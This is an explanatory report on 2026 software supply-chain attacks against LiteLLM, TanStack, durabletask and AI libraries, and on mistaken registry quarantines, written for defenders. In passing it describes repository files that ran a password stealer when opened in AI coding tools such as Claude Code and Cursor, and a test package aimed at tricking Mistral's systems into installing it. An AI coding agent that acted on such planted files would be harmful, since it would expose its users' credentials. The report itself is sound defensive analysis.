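These reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, what happened and what they can do about it. The reporting rules cover products already on sale before December 2027.

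From that date, manufacturers must also keep a bill of materials, but it only has to list the components they use directly. A product that includes CrewAI could meet that minimum without mentioning LiteLLM. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular format or require "not affected" statements, as *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* notes.

The duty falls mainly on the companies that build these components into products. A registry doesn't become a manufacturer just by hosting other people's packages, nor does a volunteer who publishes a package without any commercial activity. The Act probably wouldn't cover the furniture company's website, but it probably would cover an app that customers install to identify chair parts. If a new malware advisory named a component in the app, the company would need to find out quickly whether the advisory was right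 and whether it had ever shipped the bad version, because the 24 hours start once it knows of a reportable incident.

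## When is it safe to put a component back into service?

A package can be safe to install again while the machines that ran its malicious version are still dangerous, so the registry, the project's maintainers and each downstream user need to check different things before they restore anything. LiteLLM went through quarantine and restoration in March 2026 and had to start again in October.

### LiteLLM from theft to clean release

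The March attack on LiteLLM started in Trivy, a free program that scans software for known flaws. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a poisoned version of Trivy, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and publish its software.

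The poisoned Trivy scanner stole LiteLLM's PyPI token, a long password that software uses to publish releases. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses in the pipeline. The pipeline didn't require a specific version of Trivy, so it fetched the bad one. All its steps ran in one shared environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for the publishing step. The token was also permanent, so the attackers could save it for later.

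On 24 March they used it to upload version 1.82.7 straight to PyPI, without touching LiteLLM's source code, and uploaded 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company, which was the first to report the malware, found it because of a crash on an engineer's machine. The malicious code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started and launched another copy of Python, which ran the code again, and this repeated until the machine crashed. The repetition was a bug in the malware, and a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

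| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March, 10:39 | Attackers upload 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | Attackers upload 1.82.8 |
| about 11:58 | PyPI receives the first of 13 reports |
| about 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the project |
| by 16:00 | LiteLLM and PyPI delete both bad releases |
| by 20:15 | PyPI lifts the quarantine |
| 27 March | LiteLLM publishes a list of releases it has checked |
| 30 March | LiteLLM publishes a clean new version, 1.83.0 |

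The times of the first report and the quarantine come from adding PyPI's intervals to the time of the first upload. People downloaded the two releases more than 119,000 times before PyPI closed the project.

LiteLLM stopped publishing while it cleaned up. It replaced its keys for PyPI, GitHub and its container registries, changed its maintainer accounts, and brought in Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. It also deleted about 6,000 old branches (side copies of the code), because an attacker can use a branch to run commands in a project's pipeline.

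The company also had to check whether the attackers had tampered with older versions, so its staff examined the previous 20 PyPI releases, from 1.81.3 to 1.82.6. According to LiteLLM, they downloaded each published file, calculated its fingerprint, searched it for traces of the malware and compared its contents with the source code it was supposed to come from. The comparison is the most valuable check, because a search for known traces finds only malware that somebody has already described. An outside security firm, Veria Labs, reviewed the results, and LiteLLM published the fingerprints so that users could check their own copies.

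LiteLLM also confirmed that nobody had added malicious code to its main branch, since comparing files with the source code only helps if the source is clean. LiteLLM released the new version six days after the attack, from a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments and tighter publishing controls.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM says the bad releases were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) puts the quarantine at around 11:25, which fits the shorter figure, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours.

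Neither LiteLLM nor PyPI explains the difference, but PyPI's figure is much more likely to be right. PyPI has the records of its own actions, and by its timing the first report arrived more than half an hour after LiteLLM thought the quarantine had begun. The total of 119,000 downloads also supports PyPI's figure, because it is more than 40 minutes of average traffic would produce. PyPI's estimate of 1,700 LiteLLM installs a minute gives 68,000 in that time, even if every install fetched a bad version, and Snyk's higher estimate of 3.4 million downloads a day gives about 94,000. Traffic on a busy Tuesday could be well above these averages, so the downloads alone don't settle the question.

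LiteLLM wrote its notice during the investigation, and the 40-minute figure was probably an early estimate that nobody corrected. Journalists were still repeating it in August.

A company that searched its build logs only for the 40 minutes after 10:39 would miss nearly two hours in which its machines could have installed the malware. LiteLLM was more cautious in its instructions than in its estimate, and told users to check everything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00. A company with a private package store should search past 16:00, because the store may have kept supplying its copy of the malware.

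### What the registry has to check

PyPI reopened LiteLLM on the evening of the attack, six days before a new version was available. This was reasonable, because a registry only has to confirm that the bad files are gone and that the attacker can no longer publish. It can reopen a project without knowing how the attacker got the token, as long as the token no longer works.

Reopening also let people reinstall older versions before LiteLLM had published the results of its checks on them, and perhaps before it had finished those checks. The older versions turned out to be clean, but PyPI still let owners add files to old releases at the time, so a user who went back to 1.82.6 that evening was assuming that nobody had added a malicious file to it.

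A registry should confirm a recovery with the maintainers through a channel other than the project's account, such as a phone number it already has or a video call, because an attacker may control that account. During the LiteLLM attack, someone used the owner's GitHub account to close the public discussion of the malware as "not planned", while hundreds of bots flooded it with junk. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had probably taken over the author's accounts completely.

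PyPI also persuaded LiteLLM and telnyx to adopt Trusted Publishers. With this system, maintainers tell PyPI which build pipeline may publish their project's releases, and PyPI gives that pipeline a new short-lived token for each release. An attacker who steals a token has to use it almost immediately.

### What the maintainer has to check

The maintainers have the harder job because they have to find out how the attacker got in. LiteLLM's second compromise shows how difficult this can be, even for a team that has just dealt with an earlier one.

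IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes how, after March, LiteLLM moved its releases to a private repository, signed its container images and let only an account tied to one laptop in its office approve a release. But on 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed version 1.107.0, which contained a password stealer.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. That token gave the attacker control of every repository without a second proof of identity.

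The attacker used this access to steal two more engineers' tokens. They then proposed a change to the release settings, but couldn't get it approved because LiteLLM had restricted who could approve it. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and pointed the pipeline at a repository called `Berri-AI/litellm`, which differs from the real `BerriAI/litellm` by one hyphen.

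Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to ship bug fixes faster, letting any two engineers approve a release. The office laptop was therefore no longer an obstacle. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The consulting firm Ankura (2026) reports that nobody has established a link between the two attacks. The exposed key also dates from two months after the first attack, so the March recovery probably didn't leave this vulnerability open. The March repairs mostly protected the pipeline from an attacker who had stolen a publishing token or poisoned a tool, and did much less against one who controlled an owner's account and could remove the protections.

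LiteLLM's first theory about the October attack was also wrong. The day after, Help Net Security reported that the company suspected a recently patched flaw in the internal tool. If LiteLLM had only installed the patch and reopened, the master key would still have worked. Instead, the company assumed the attacker had all of its credentials, removed all but one account from its GitHub organization, and began revoking every token. That is very disruptive, but it is the right choice when maintainers don't yet know how the attacker got in.

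On 23 October the company also replaced the key that signs its container images, and in November it stopped using a stored signing key altogether. Malware had been signed with the old key, so users could no longer treat a valid signature from it as a sign of safety.

LiteLLM had PyPI frozen within about half an hour of learning of the attack, but the bad container images stayed available for almost another hour because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to them. Several of the images had general labels such as `latest`, so servers that pulled the newest LiteLLM image got the malware. A maintainer has to remove a bad release from every place that distributes it before calling it gone.

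### What a valid attestation proves

Malware can have a valid provenance attestation, which is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a file. Users can check a restored component's attestation to confirm that the release came from the project, but on 11 May 2026 attackers published malware that passed this check.

The target was TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages for building websites. One of them, `@tanstack/react-router`, has more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* (2026). InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. All the malicious versions had valid attestations.

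The attackers published to npm without stealing a password. They exploited an unsafe setting that ran the project's automation on changes proposed by strangers, and used it to plant files in a cache, where a pipeline keeps material between runs to save time. TanStack's own release process later loaded those files. The malicious code then read the short-lived publishing token from the machine's memory and immediately used it to publish. The attestations were accurate because TanStack's pipeline had produced the packages.

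Short-lived tokens didn't help here either. They stop an attacker from using a stolen token days later, as TeamPCP did with LiteLLM's, but this attacker was already inside the pipeline when the pipeline received its token.

An attestation can still catch a simpler attack.

| Attack in 2026 | How the malicious release got out | Would checking its provenance have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Direct upload with a stolen token | Yes, if users already expected attestations from LiteLLM |
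| durabletask, May | Direct upload with a stolen token | Yes, on the same condition |
| TanStack, May | The project's real pipeline, with malicious files in its cache | No |
| LiteLLM, October | The project's real pipeline, pointed at a look-alike repository | Only if someone compared the repository's name with the real one |

In the October attack, the build record for LiteLLM's container image listed `Berri-AI/litellm` as its source. Anyone who checked that name carefully could have spotted the attack, but a tool that checked only for a valid signature would have passed the image.

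A missing or wrong attestation is therefore a good reason to keep a release out of service, but a valid one is a weak reason to restore it, because its value depends on whether the pipeline was secure when it built the release. After an attack like TanStack's, users should ignore attestations from before the repair and ask what the maintainers fixed. Changing passwords would not have been enough for TanStack, because the weakness was in its automation.

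Someone outside the project noticed the TanStack attack after about 20 minutes. According to devtake, TanStack admitted that it had no alert for unplanned releases. Such an alert takes little effort to set up and works whether or not a release's attestation is valid. It would have made the attack hard to miss, since 84 releases went out in six minutes.

### durabletask and the account that came back

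Microsoft's `durabletask` is a Python package for running long jobs reliably. On 19 May, attackers used a stolen PyPI token to publish three malicious releases of it. Snyk's *Embedded Malicious Code Affecting durabletask package* (2026) reports that they probably got the token by taking over a GitHub account with access to the project and extracting the secrets stored there.

Microsoft confirmed at 18:04 UTC, less than two hours after the first upload, that it had yanked the releases on PyPI. Yanking doesn't block every install, but OSV's record from June describes the releases as removed. The record also lists the older versions as good and reports a new one, 1.5.0, so the package had recovered by the registry's test.

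On 5 June, 17 days after the first attack, someone used the same contributor's account to add malicious files to `Azure/durabletask`, a related GitHub repository. Kurmi (2026) explains in *Microsoft's durabletask PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* that the files ran a password stealer when a developer opened the repository in any of four popular coding tools, including Claude Code and Cursor. The change's description falsely presented it as an ordinary edit. GitHub blocked the repository the same day, in a sweep that took down 73 Microsoft repositories.

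Kurmi sees two possible explanations. Either Microsoft didn't replace all of the contributor's credentials in May, or the malware stole the new ones. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* favors the first, arguing that whoever held the credentials in May "plausibly never fully lost them", but it treats the link to a wider campaign as circumstantial. The public evidence doesn't show which is right. Either would mean the recovery was incomplete. In the second case, replacing credentials isn't enough, because a contributor whose computer is still infected will leak each new password as soon as it is typed.

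Replacing the PyPI token alone would have left the attackers in control of the GitHub account, from which they could probably have taken the replacement too. The June attack also didn't touch the durabletask package on PyPI, so on 5 June a company that had installed version 1.5.0 was safe, but one of its developers who opened the source code to study it might not have been.

### Why an older version doesn't undo a theft

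Suppose the furniture company's build server installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 at noon on 24 March, and a developer put 1.82.6 back that evening. The chatbot now runs on clean code, but the malware has already sent the attackers the key to the company's language-model account, and perhaps the password to the database with customers' names and photographs. The attackers can use both from their own computers, and nothing on the company's server will look wrong.

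Attackers can also move fast. People downloaded the October release of LiteLLM about 49,000 times, and within four and a half hours of its upload the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which of Amazon's AI models each account could use (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, citing the security firm Wiz). A company that waited until the next morning to replace its keys would have been too late to prevent this.

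Stolen credentials can also remain dangerous for a long time. In August, five months after the March attack, the security firm Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data. It traced 118,829 files, taken from machines that build and test software, to 2,488 corporate domains. News stories were probably wrong to blame LiteLLM for all of it. Arghire, a reporter at SecurityWeek, added a correction after another firm, SOCRadar, found that most of the organizations had lost their data earlier, likely through Trivy. The security company Corgea (2026) notes that the figures count exposed organizations, not confirmed break-ins.

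The archive still gives companies a reason to review what they did in March, especially if they only removed the package. They can't count on being warned. Many of the files contained passwords and keys but no company name, so Hudson Rock could not identify their owners.

Many people leave stolen credentials in place. After an earlier attack on npm packages in November 2025, Wiz found that more than 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked on 1 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* (2025). The attack was only about a week old by then, so some owners may have revoked their tokens later.

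Which credentials a company needs to replace depends on which machine ran the malware, because that determines what the malware could read. Of the two March releases, version 1.82.7 ran its malicious code only when a program loaded a particular part of LiteLLM, while 1.82.8 ran it every time Python started. After 1.82.7, a company may not need to replace credentials if it can prove that nothing loaded that part, but proving this is usually more work than replacing them.

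Removing the package also doesn't remove what the malware installed. The March version tried to leave a hidden program that restarted with the machine and, on servers in a cluster, to spread to the other servers. The durabletask malware disguised itself as a database monitoring service. Sonatype, a software-security firm, advised rebuilding affected systems from a known clean state in many cases, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). A company that rebuilds should first empty its installers' caches, or it may reinstall the bad release from its own disk.

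LiteLLM warned in October that a machine could be infected even without the files that researchers list as signs of the malware. A build log showing which version the server fetched is better evidence, and a server that fetched the compromised version should count as infected whatever is on its disk now.

### Replacing credentials in the right order

The Trivy attack that led to LiteLLM's resulted from a failed recovery. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, had disclosed an earlier break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but this took a few days. Aqua says the attacker could have used an old token that still worked to read the new secrets as they were created. On 19 March the attackers published a poisoned version of the scanner.

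It is safest to revoke all credentials at once. If this isn't possible, the company should start with those that can read or create others, such as an owner's GitHub token, a cloud administrator's key or a password manager login. It should do this from a computer that never ran the malware.

Creating a new key often leaves the old one working, so the old key must also be revoked, a step people forget. This happened with LiteLLM's master key, which the company knew in May had to be revoked and had on a list. The best evidence that a key has been revoked is that it is refused when someone tries it.

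The attacker may also have made new credentials. In October LiteLLM found a user account in its internal tool that had an innocent-looking name and that nobody recognized. Replacing the staff's passwords would not have affected it. The company should compare its accounts, keys and permissions with a list from before the attack and remove whatever it can't explain.

Some recent malware does damage when it loses its access. Borecraft (2026) describes a component in the TanStack wave that erases files if someone revokes the stolen token. The malware from November 2025 could also delete a user's home folder under certain conditions. Someone who follows the usual advice and revokes the token first could lose the files on the infected machine, along with the evidence.

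The company should freeze the machine before it revokes any credentials. It can pause a rented cloud server and save a copy of its disk and memory. It can switch off a laptop at the power button, which loses what was in memory but keeps the disk. Disconnecting the machine from the network is less reliable, because a program that checks a token online may treat a lost connection like a revoked token.

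This should take minutes and must not delay revocation, because attackers test stolen keys within hours. Many build servers hold only data that the company can recreate, so it can revoke their credentials immediately. If an infected laptop is on a plane with its owner, it is usually better to revoke the tokens and risk the laptop's files than to leave the customer database open until the plane lands. That decision is easy if the laptop is backed up regularly.

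### A restoration checklist

Some of the steps below can start before others are finished. A downstream user can return to an older release before the maintainers publish a new one, as long as the older release's fingerprint matches one on the maintainers' list and the user's own machines are clean. If complete build logs show that the user never installed the bad release, the user can skip the steps from freezing machines to rebuilding them.

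| Step | Who | Evidence that it is done |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the bad releases | Registry | A request for the exact version fails, on every registry that carried it and under general labels such as `latest` |
| Secure the publishing account | Registry, with the maintainer | The old tokens fail, and the maintainers have confirmed the list of owners through a separate channel |
| Find the way in | Maintainer | An account of the attack from first access to upload, backed by logs; without one, proof that every credential has changed |
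| Close it | Maintainer | Old credentials fail, no unexplained accounts remain, and someone has reviewed the pipeline's permissions, caches and branches |
| Check earlier releases | Maintainer, and ideally an outside reviewer | Every published file matches its source code, and its fingerprint is public |
| Publish a clean release | Maintainer | A build from after the repair, with an attestation that names the right repository |
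| Find out who installed the bad release | Downstream user | Build logs, lock files and container images for the whole period of exposure, including indirect dependencies |
| Freeze affected machines | Downstream user | A saved copy of each disk, made before anyone revokes a credential |
| Replace credentials | Downstream user | A list of everything each machine could read, with a refused login for every old credential |
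| Look for misuse | Downstream user | Access logs from the installation to the last revocation, with every unfamiliar login, account and key explained |
| Rebuild machines | Downstream user | A system image from before the attack, empty installer caches, and no traffic to the attackers' addresses afterwards |
| Return to service | Downstream user | An exact version in the setup file whose fingerprint matches the published one, and a test of the product with the new credentials |

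## How do safe components get quarantined?

LiteLLM had been poisoned, so quarantining it protected people. Other components have become unavailable even though they were safe or had only one bad release among dozens of good ones. This can happen when a component is linked to an account involved in an attack, a block is too broad, or a scanning rule or the registry's own software is faulty. People could also file false reports on purpose, though that seems rare.

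### Guilt by association

Stylus is a tool for writing style sheets, the files that set a web page's colors and layout. In July 2025 developers were downloading it about three million times a week, many without knowing it, because other packages install it. On 23 July npm replaced it with a security placeholder, and GitHub published an advisory describing it as malware.

Nobody had tampered with stylus. According to Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage*, an account belonging to one of its maintainers had published a different package that was malicious. npm banned the account, and every package connected with the account, including stylus, was marked as malicious. It is unclear whether a person or a program made that decision.

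When an account publishes malware, its owner is either a criminal or an honest developer whose login a criminal has stolen. Either way, the criminal may be able to publish to the account's other packages, so npm had good reason to lock the account and examine stylus. But npm wrote in its placeholder that stylus "contained malicious code", stating a suspicion as fact. Checkmarx's researchers looked into stylus shortly after the report and found no evidence of malicious code.

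Stylus was unavailable on npm for about 12 hours, and builds that fetched it directly from there failed. In the forum thread *Stylus*, a user of the web application framework Frappe reported that they couldn't build a Frappe server image because one of Frappe's tools needed Stylus. The Stylus maintainers publicized the problem on social media, then worked with GitHub and npm to confirm that the package had never contained malicious code, and npm restored it.

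Companies with a private package store had a much shorter outage or none. The store had its own copy of stylus, which npm's removal didn't affect, so the company's security staff could read the code, decide that the report was wrong and keep supplying the package. Checkmarx notes that even a store that automatically copies whatever developers request gives a company this option.

A private store doesn't help if the company's tools block everything named in a malware advisory, because the advisory can be wrong too, as it was with stylus. The store also holds only the versions that someone has already requested. The delay that helped with stylus is dangerous when the malware is real, as it was with LiteLLM.

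Removing everything tied to an account can also free its package names for attackers to claim. In an earlier case, npm wrongly deleted a user called `floatdrop`, along with that user's packages. The first complaint about a failed installation came 22 minutes later, according to npm's incident report, and npm restored the user 41 minutes after the deletion. In the meantime, other people published their own packages under eleven of the vacant names. Ten were exact copies of the missing code, and the eleventh contained text from the Bible. None was harmful, but an attacker could have used those names to send malware to everyone who depended on the originals. The placeholder that npm put on stylus at least prevented that.

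### Seventy-three repositories in 105 seconds

On 5 June 2026, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, disabled 73 Microsoft code repositories between 16:00:50 and 16:02:35 UTC. OpenSourceMalware published the full list. Most belonged to Azure Functions, which runs customers' code without their having to manage a server. Several were AI samples that developers copy to get started, including one on fine-tuning language models, a chatbot that looks up answers in a database, and an example of several AI agents working together. GitHub also disabled the repository for Windows driver documentation.

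The removal of the `Azure/functions-action` repository caused the most trouble. Other people's build pipelines use this script to send new code to Azure Functions, and every pipeline that referred to it stopped with an error. If the furniture company's chatbot ran on Azure Functions, it would have kept answering customers, but the developers couldn't have used the script to release a fix.

Microsoft's customers had little information. According to The Hacker News, visitors to a disabled repository saw a notice that GitHub staff had disabled it for violating the terms of service. Three hours after the sweep, Wallen (2026) asked on Microsoft's support site, in *GitHub action `Azure/functions-action` down*, whether to switch to something else. A Microsoft moderator blamed "an internal management issue" and suggested other ways to deploy. The next day another user asked, "Why is this mentioned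 nowhere?" The moderator later said access was back.

Microsoft restored the repositories in stages. Its spokesperson, Ben Hope, first said that some were back and others might stay offline while work continued, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*. *GitHub disables Microsoft repos pushing password-stealing malware* (Toulas, 2026) reported that all 73 were back and considered clean by 9 June.

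How much of this was false quarantine depends on how many repositories were infected, and the public evidence covers only one. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes a malicious change to `Azure/durabletask`, made with an account that attackers had already used in May. Blocking that repository was correct. Microsoft has spoken only of "potential malicious content" in the rest. *GitHub nukes 70+ Microsoft repos, breaks CI/CD pipelines, following suspected worm infections* (Cyber Tzar, 2026) reports that Microsoft also warned a small number of customers who may have downloaded material from "the affected repositories". The plural may mean that Microsoft found more than one infection, or it may be loose wording. My best guess is that most of the 72 others were clean.

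A block of a few hours on the whole durabletask family, which took up at least nine of the 73 places, still looks reasonable to me given the uncertainty. The attacker had dated the malicious change to March 2020, so anyone skimming the latest changes by date could have missed it. The attacker had also marked it so that the project's automatic tests wouldn't run. StepSecurity, Kurmi's company, couldn't rule out that the attacker had used a different contributor's access and faked the name on the change. If so, GitHub couldn't have used one person's permissions to work out which repositories were exposed.

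The case for quarantine is weaker for the Windows driver documentation, and weakest for `functions-action`, because so many outsiders depended on it. Nobody has published the rule used to pick the 73 repositories. OpenSourceMalware thinks GitHub chose them by organization and ownership rather than by evidence about each one. But Microsoft has far more than 73 repositories in those organizations, so something must have narrowed the choice. GitHub may have chosen the repositories that the suspect account could change, which would be a much better reason to quarantine them.

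It is also unclear who decided to take the repositories offline. The notice named GitHub's staff, while OpenSourceMalware and Kurmi both infer from the speed that an automatic system acted. Techzine's *Microsoft investigates malware in GitHub repos* reports that Microsoft confirmed it took them offline intentionally. These accounts can all be true if an automatic system acted first and Microsoft then chose to keep the repositories closed during its review.

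OpenSourceMalware advised users to refer to `functions-action` by commit hash instead of by the movable label `v1`. This helps protect against a tampered script, but it wouldn't have kept pipelines running, because a disabled repository doesn't supply any version. OpenSourceMalware concedes that a pipeline with a fixed hash would fail too, only more predictably. To keep deploying, a company would have needed its own copy of the script or another deployment method it had already tried.

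### Clean versions of AI libraries

PyPI's project-wide quarantines put clean versions of three widely used AI libraries out of reach in the space of two weeks in 2026.

The first was `lightning`, the PyPI name of PyTorch Lightning, on 30 April. Borecraft noted at the time that nobody could install version 2.6.1 from January, although nobody had identified it as malicious. StableBuild, which keeps dated copies of PyPI, listed the older version 2.5.4 as "deleted" around that day and included an installer's error message. PyPI probably hadn't deleted it, since its administrators removed only the two bad releases. A quarantined version and a deleted one look the same to an installer that doesn't check the project's status.

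On 11 May an attacker published a malicious version of `guardrails-ai`, a package that checks a language model's inputs and outputs. Researchers spotted it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026) recommends going back to version 0.10.0, either by installing that version from PyPI or by installing it from the project's source code on GitHub. Installing from PyPI would have failed during the quarantine for anyone without a saved copy.

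The record appeared on 19 May and still describes the quarantine as active, so clean versions may have been unavailable for a week or more. A clean new release, 0.10.2, was available by 5 June, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026). Users of the clean versions also faced an interruption on 13 May, when the company behind the package canceled all access keys for its Guardrails Hub and Snowglobe services.

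The third library was `mistralai`, which programs use to call the models of the French AI company Mistral. Mistral (2026) reports that attackers published one malicious PyPI version, 2.4.6, in the first hour of 12 May UTC, and that it was gone about three hours later. Earlier versions were clean. In *About requirements.txt for Agentic AI*, a student on an online course about AI agents describes trying to set up the course's software during the quarantine. The course's package list gave no version number for `mistralai`, so any clean release would have worked, but the installer found no versions at all ("from versions: none"). The student asked whether the package was essential and whether there was a way around the error.

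Public sources don't establish how long PyPI's quarantine of the mistralai project lasted. Mistral marked the incident as mitigated on 13 May. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), dated 18 May, includes the sentence "The mistralai PyPI project is currently quarantined", which may be left over from an earlier draft. GitLab's page still had that sentence on 14 June, along with a note that no solution was available. PyPI is the better place to check whether a project is currently quarantined, because advisories often go out of date without being corrected. Mistral has since resumed regular releases, according to Snyk's listing.

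For everyone who needed a clean version, all three were false quarantines. They were still defensible in the first hours, because PyPI has no published way to quarantine a single release and didn't yet know whether the attackers could publish another. That justification ends once the maintainers have replaced the stolen credentials and PyPI has deleted the bad release. PyPI reopened LiteLLM about seven hours after quarantining it, but users probably waited much longer for a clean version of `guardrails-ai`. The difference may come from how quickly each project's maintainers could show they had regained control, but neither PyPI nor the maintainers have published an explanation.

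### Crude rules and faulty tools

A scanner can also flag a component that has no connection to an attack. The Computer Incident Response Center Luxembourg (CIRCL) publishes a model on Hugging Face that estimates how severe a software flaw is from a written description. Hugging Face put an unsafe warning on it and on some of CIRCL's other repositories. In the thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the owners wrote that they were "pretty sure" the warning was wrong. The reply pointed them to Hugging Face's page on pickle scanning, which describes its lists of safe and unsafe functions as a best effort. A crude rule about imported functions is therefore the likely cause, but nobody in the thread confirmed it.

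The label blocked no downloads, but it was embarrassing, because people go to an incident response center for advice on which files to trust.

*Dataset flagged as unsafe due to false positive* describes another, more disruptive case. The owner of a private dataset reports that Hugging Face's antivirus scan had found pickle malware in several parquet files. Parquet is a table format that doesn't itself use pickle, although a column can contain pickled objects. The owner checked the files with VirusTotal, a free service that runs many antivirus programs, and with a local copy of ClamAV, the software Hugging Face uses. Neither found anything. The warnings on individual files disappeared after 24 hours, but the dataset itself stayed flagged for another day, during which the owner couldn't publish it. A Hugging Face employee apologized and blamed a brief problem with ClamAV that the company had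 since fixed.

A user in the thread suggested that compressed parquet files sometimes set off the scanner by accident. This is plausible in principle, because compressed data looks close to random and a rule that searches for a short byte sequence will sometimes match it by chance. A particular four-byte sequence appears in a random gigabyte about one time in five. Each extra byte makes a chance match about 256 times rarer, so a well-written rule hardly ever has this problem. The employee's explanation fits the case better, since the flags went away without any change to the files.

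An advisory can be false or cover too many versions. On 4 June 2026 GitHub published a malware advisory covering every version of `supabase`, an npm package for working with the Supabase database service. GitHub told anyone with the package to treat their computer as fully compromised and replace every password and key on it, from a different machine. OSV's *MAL-2026-5187* (2026) attributes the advisory's withdrawal two and a half hours later to a false detection. A later entry in the record's log names a single version, a beta release, so the suspicion may have concerned only that one. If so, the advisory would have been far too broad even if the detection had been right. OpenSSF's shared database imported the advisory within nine minutes and the withdrawal after 26 minutes.

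In other cases the scanner isn't involved, as with the name collisions that made GitHub pause its malware alerts in 2022. In June 2026 npm attached its security placeholders to at least 13 packages with single-character names, such as `c`, `x` and `4`. *npm Tooling Bug Incorrectly Marks One-Character Packages as Security Holders* (Gooding, 2026) quotes npm's admission that a bug in its own tools caused this. The old versions were still there, but the `latest` label now pointed to the placeholder, so anyone who asked for the newest version got a package with nothing useful in it.

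npm corrected the packages on 9 June, the day Gooding's article appeared, and the damage seems to have been small. The error could still outlast the correction in some projects. If a developer created a lock file while the labels were wrong, it may name the placeholder as the exact version to install, and every later build will obey it. Gooding advises searching lock files for `0.0.1-security`.

### False reports on purpose

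A deliberately false report could do the same damage as a mistaken one. A company might want a rival's package removed, or an attacker might want a security tool to be unavailable for a few hours. There seems to be no documented case of a deliberately false report getting a safe package or model quarantined, but such a case would be hard to recognize because the report can look exactly like an honest mistake.

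PyPI's proposed limit on the weight of ordinary users' reports and GitHub's cap on imported advisories would both make such an attack less effective. On Hugging Face, a false report by itself could at most make the owner look bad.

These defenses all deal with the report, but the stylus case suggests an easier attack that doesn't need one. An attacker who stole the login of one maintainer of a popular package could publish obvious malware under a new name and wait for the registry to ban the account and everything connected with it. The ban would take down the popular package even though the attacker never changed it. A registry can prevent this by locking the account out of all its packages at once and then judging each package on its own files.

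Security tests are a harder case, because a report about the package may be accurate even though the package is harmless. Someone uploaded a package called `mistral-evals` to PyPI, using the name of a real Mistral project that had never been registered there. Its PyPI page, *mistral-evals*, describes it as an authorized test of whether Mistral's systems could be tricked into installing a stranger's package. PyPI was right to quarantine it whether or not the description was true, since an attacker could write the same description, and a user who wanted the real project could have installed this one by mistake.

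### Getting a mistake reversed

How long an error lasts varies enormously.

| Component | Time until correction | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| `supabase` | 2.5 hours | GitHub withdrew the advisory |
| `stylus` | About 12 hours | A social media campaign, then a review by the maintainers, GitHub and npm |
| Parquet dataset | About 2 days | The scanner fault cleared |
| Microsoft's repositories | Up to 4 days | Microsoft's review |
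| `@myop/react` and `@myop/react-remote` | 88 days | GitHub withdrew the advisories |

The last row concerns two little-known npm packages. OSV's *MAL-2025-3750* (2025) and OSV's *MAL-2025-3751* (2025) both date from 12 May 2025, and GitHub withdrew them about a minute apart on 8 August, explaining that the packages were not malware. Perhaps nobody complained until August, and GitHub acted quickly once it heard. When npm removes a package with three million weekly downloads, thousands of developers notice within hours and some of them complain. But a false accusation against a small package may go unchallenged, because the owner may be the only person who knows it is false and may not have heard about it.

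How to appeal is often unclear as well. GitHub's notice on the Microsoft repositories at least directed owners to its support team. CIRCL's staff, who handle security incidents, had to ask on a public forum what Hugging Face's procedure was. The person who replied admitted to not knowing much about it and copied out a passage with a general email address. As worded, the passage is for people who agree with Hugging Face that a flagged item is unsafe, though it is presumably meant for those who think the item is safe. The dataset's owner got an answer only after people in the thread had tagged Hugging Face staff by name.

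Other users advised the dataset's owner to rewrite the flagged files in a different form, or to make a trivial edit so that the scanner would run again. The trivial edit is harmless. Rewriting the files may clear the flag, but it also destroys the evidence of what triggered it, and someone hiding real malware would do the same. An owner who has to rewrite a file should keep the original and its fingerprint so that staff can still examine it and fix the scanner's rule.

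### Harms beyond downtime

A malware accusation tends to keep circulating after it is retracted. In June, OSV's page on `supabase` still had the title "Malicious code in supabase (npm)", with the withdrawal explained further down. StableBuild's page on the clean version 2.5.4 of `lightning` has a banner stating that `lightning` "was reported malicious", which is true of the project but misleading about that version. News coverage can spread the damage further. TechRadar reported in a headline that hackers had compromised more than 70 Microsoft repositories, though there is published evidence of a malicious change in only one. Microsoft will survive such coverage, but people might never again install a small package maintained by a volunteer.

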